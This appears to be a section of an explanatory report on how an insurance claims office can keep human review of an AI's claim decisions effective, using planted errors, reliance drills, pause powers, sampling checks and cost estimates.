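An office can also give people and the AI different parts of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues linked this arrangement to better results in their meta-analysis. The AI could read the invoices, add them up and look up the policy limits. The clerk would decide whether the account of the damage makes sense and whether to phone the claimant, which is useful even when the AI makes no mistakes.

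An AI that has to do the whole job can still present its work in parts. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which people could better check and steer an AI's data analysis when it broke the task into smaller goals and assumptions that they could edit. In another study, though, showing the whole solution reduced reliance on wrong answers more than showing only part of it.

Splitting the job has drawbacks too. Someone has to redesign it, each handover takes time, and reviewers can miss errors that show only when the parts are read together. If one person approves the invoices and another approves the cover, neither may notice that a burst pipe has supposedly damaged only a hall carpet. Someone should still read some claims from beginning to end.

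### The power to stop, and the time to look

Suppose a reviewer finds that the AI has misread three invoices from the same builder. The reviewer can correct those three, but another 40 may be on their way to other reviewers. Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting a single output from changing the system to prevent future harm. Different people may be responsible for each. Reviewers need a quick way to reach whoever can change the system, and in the meantime they should be able to pause the affected claims themselves.

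No experiment described here tested how much the power to pause a system helps. The case for it rests on examples such as Robodebt, where staff saw the problem and couldn't stop it. A mistaken pause delays correct payments, so a manager might have to confirm or lift each pause within two hours. The power is useless if reviewers fear the consequences of using it, or if the stop button doesn't work. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, recommends practising a stop and recording how long it takes.

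Reviewers also need enough time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how strongly experts' final estimates in a pathology task depended on their own independent estimates and on an AI's advice. Without time pressure, their own estimates had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's advice 0.41. Under time pressure, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

An office can protect reviewers' time by limiting how many claims each reviewer gets. On busy days, the AI could pay small claims on its own, within limits a manager has set, and reviewers could check a sample afterwards. Ghanem expects that at high volumes, checking a sample of decisions within well-chosen limits would catch more errors than having reviewers approve every one. This is plausible but untested. More time won't help reviewers who have nothing to check the AI's answer against.

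### Planting errors

The most direct way to find out whether reviewers catch errors is to plant some. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, so that supervisors can see how many the screeners spot. In the claims office, a manager could change the sum in a few of the AI's proposals each day. The software would have to stop these claims after the review so that nobody receives the wrong payment.

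Seeded errors also give reviewers more to find, which may help them stay alert when real errors are rare. Two seeded errors a day for each of the five reviewers would give the office 100 results in ten working days, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about ten percentage points. But each reviewer would have seen only 20, so an individual's rate could be off by more than 20 points, which is too imprecise for ranking people.

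Planted errors may be easier to catch than the AI's own. Ghanem proposes a ratio that can reveal this:

share of the AI's own errors that reviewers miss ÷ share of independently planted errors that they miss

A ratio of 1 means that reviewers catch planted errors and the AI's own errors equally well. Earlier, independent assessors found that the claims office's reviewers missed 62% of the AI's errors. If the same reviewers miss only 40% of planted errors, the ratio is about 1.6, and the planted errors make the office's review look better than it is. Reviewers may miss more of the AI's own errors because those errors tend to look plausible, or because the reviewers have read the AI's explanation and adopted its assumptions.

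### Checking overrides and approvals

This ratio depends on the AI's real errors, which assessors find by re-examining random samples of overrides and approvals. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proposes counting errors corrected, errors missed, correct proposals wrongly changed, and cases that reviewers couldn't settle and passed on. The unsettled cases matter because reviewers who aren't allowed to say they don't know will guess. Lonkar would also record what the reviewer did, why, and how long it took.

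If assessors check a sample of 300 approvals and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. In an office that approves 19,400 proposals a month, that would be about 190 wrong approvals a month.

An easier check is to compare the override rate with the AI's measured error rate, but as with the Polish job centres, this gives only an upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers correct.

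Mitchell and colleagues suggest also looking for patterns over time, such as reviewers spending no longer on complex cases than on simple ones. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge staff. The monitoring can also stop working once people know what managers are measuring. For example, reviewers will override more if their bonuses depend on their override rate. The office should use these figures to improve its review arrangements and keep them out of pay decisions.

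### Reliance drills

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose regularly testing reviewers with planted errors, much as companies send their own staff fake scam emails. They call someone over-reliant if that person follows the AI's advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. A drill should therefore use mistakes that the reviewer could have avoided without the AI, since missing an error that no reviewer could have found is weak evidence of over-reliance.

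The organisation first decides what kind of mistake to introduce, either by hand or by instructing the AI to mislead. It then assesses the risk. A surprise drill during normal work is more realistic, but the drill should take place in a training environment if the mistake could do serious harm before anyone stops it. Afterwards, the organisation checks that no harm was done, explains the exercise to staff and helps those who missed the mistake. If many people missed it, the organisation may need to change the system or the way people use it.

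Drills can damage morale if staff feel that their employer is always trying to trick them. Drills may also lead people to reject good advice, so a drill should include correct proposals and count how many of them reviewers change. Hunter and colleagues don't test whether drills improve review. An office could find out by giving drills to only half of its teams.

### Signs of real review

Ghanem proposes seven conditions for effective review in software security, with a way to check each one. Most of them apply equally well to claims.

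| Condition | What it requires | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Reviewers can do the task without the AI and regularly practise it | Test how many planted errors they catch unaided |
| Time | Reviewers have longer than a competent person needs | Compare typical review times with the time available, and watch the queue |
| Information | Reviewers can see the evidence, where it came from, how unsure the AI is and what it is allowed to do | Look for gaps in the records of past decisions |
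| Judging first | Reviewers record a view before they see the AI's | Count how often they do so, and how often they then disagree with the AI |
| Vigilance | Reviewers meet enough errors, including planted ones, to stay in the habit of checking | Track the catch rate, and compare overrides with the AI's error rate |
| Independence | Neither the reviewers nor the person who answers for the system belongs to the team that builds or runs it | Examine reporting lines and conflicts of interest |
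| Power to stop | Staff can halt the system before the harm spreads, and have practised doing so | Time them in a drill |

In the claims office, reviewers catch 120 of 200 planted errors in January but only 80 of 200 in June. Over the same period, the share of proposals they override falls from 4% to 2%, while assessors find that the AI is still wrong 5% of the time. The reviewers have probably become less vigilant, and the office should look at their workload before blaming them. If the AI's error rate had also halved and reviewers were still catching 120 planted errors, the fall in overrides would not be a concern.

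### Finding unrecorded work before cutting a post

None of these measures would detect the clerk's phone call about the burst pipe. Before an office cuts a clerk's post, it should find out what unrecorded work the clerk does.

An employer can start to identify a clerk's unrecorded work by having someone sit with the clerk for a few weeks, including a busy period. Asking the clerk to describe the job isn't enough, because people forget things they do automatically. When the clerk makes a call or walks over to a colleague's desk, the observer should ask what would have happened otherwise. Observation is slow, though, and people may behave differently when watched.

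The clerk and colleagues could also keep a log of exceptions, with one line for each time they do something the procedure doesn't mention. A log can cover more days than an observer can. But staff who expect the log to lead to losing their jobs will leave things out, so managers should promise not to use it in performance reviews and say honestly what they plan to do with the clerk's job.

Finally, the office can run the old and new processes side by side. Clerks handle claims as usual, and the AI decides the same claims, but nobody acts on its decisions. Where the results differ, someone finds out why. The office should also contact some claimants whose claims got the same result from both, in case both were wrong. If a problem affects one claim in 1,000, the office needs about 3,000 claims for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The office has to pay for both processes during the trial,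 and even a long trial may not show what the clerk was teaching new colleagues.

### If good review costs too much

Good review may cost more than automation saves. Suppose a reviewer costs $40 an hour and spends six minutes on each insurance claim, so each review costs $4. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer corrects half of its errors, the office reviews 40 claims for every correction, at a cost of $160. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, each correction costs $800. That may be worth paying to correct a claim for a house fire but not one for spoiled food.

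For some decisions, this is a valid objection to reviewing everything, but the office can still review expensive claims individually and cheap ones by sample. It should also include the cost of review when it decides whether to automate. A business case that treats the clerks' salaries as savings and assumes that two people can check 3,000 claims a day overstates the savings, because the office will lose that money elsewhere.

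### If reviewers learn to spot the tests

Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors. If a manager always adds a zero to the total, reviewers will soon look for extra zeros and little else. Ghanem recommends keeping test cases secret and changing them regularly. The office could base them on mistakes the AI has made, and have someone outside the team choose them.

If reviewers catch 90% of planted errors but assessors find that they catch only 38% of real ones, the planted errors have probably become too familiar. Reviewers can't spot the assessors' checks while deciding claims, because assessors choose which claims to check afterward. An office that can run only one kind of test should therefore re-examine a random sample of decided claims.

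### When to automate fully, and when not to

Ghanem would let software act alone when mistakes do little harm, people can easily undo them, outsiders can't easily manipulate the system, and an independent check exists. Small claims for spoiled food may qualify, at least where the law doesn't require a person to decide. Approving each payment by hand would mostly delay it, and a customer who is underpaid by $60 can complain and receive the rest a week later.

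People then need a way to appeal to someone who can change the decision, and the office should treat a successful appeal as a reason to look for the same mistake in other claims. Robodebt's managers corrected only the debts that people had successfully challenged. The office should also tell claimants what it assumed. A letter that says "we have paid for one carpet because you listed damage to one room" gives the claimant with the burst pipe a reason to call. Some people still won't call, so the office should phone a random sample of those who didn't appeal.

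Other decisions are better left to people. A review step offers little protection if a mistake would do serious, irreversible harm and reviewers can't reliably tell whether the AI is right. The same is true if the important facts usually come from talking to the person affected. Green would require public agencies to show in a trial that their reviewers catch enough errors, and any organisation that can't show this should not automate such a decision. It can still use AI for parts of the work that are easy to check, such as adding up the invoices after a house fire, while an experienced clerk visits the family and decides the claim.
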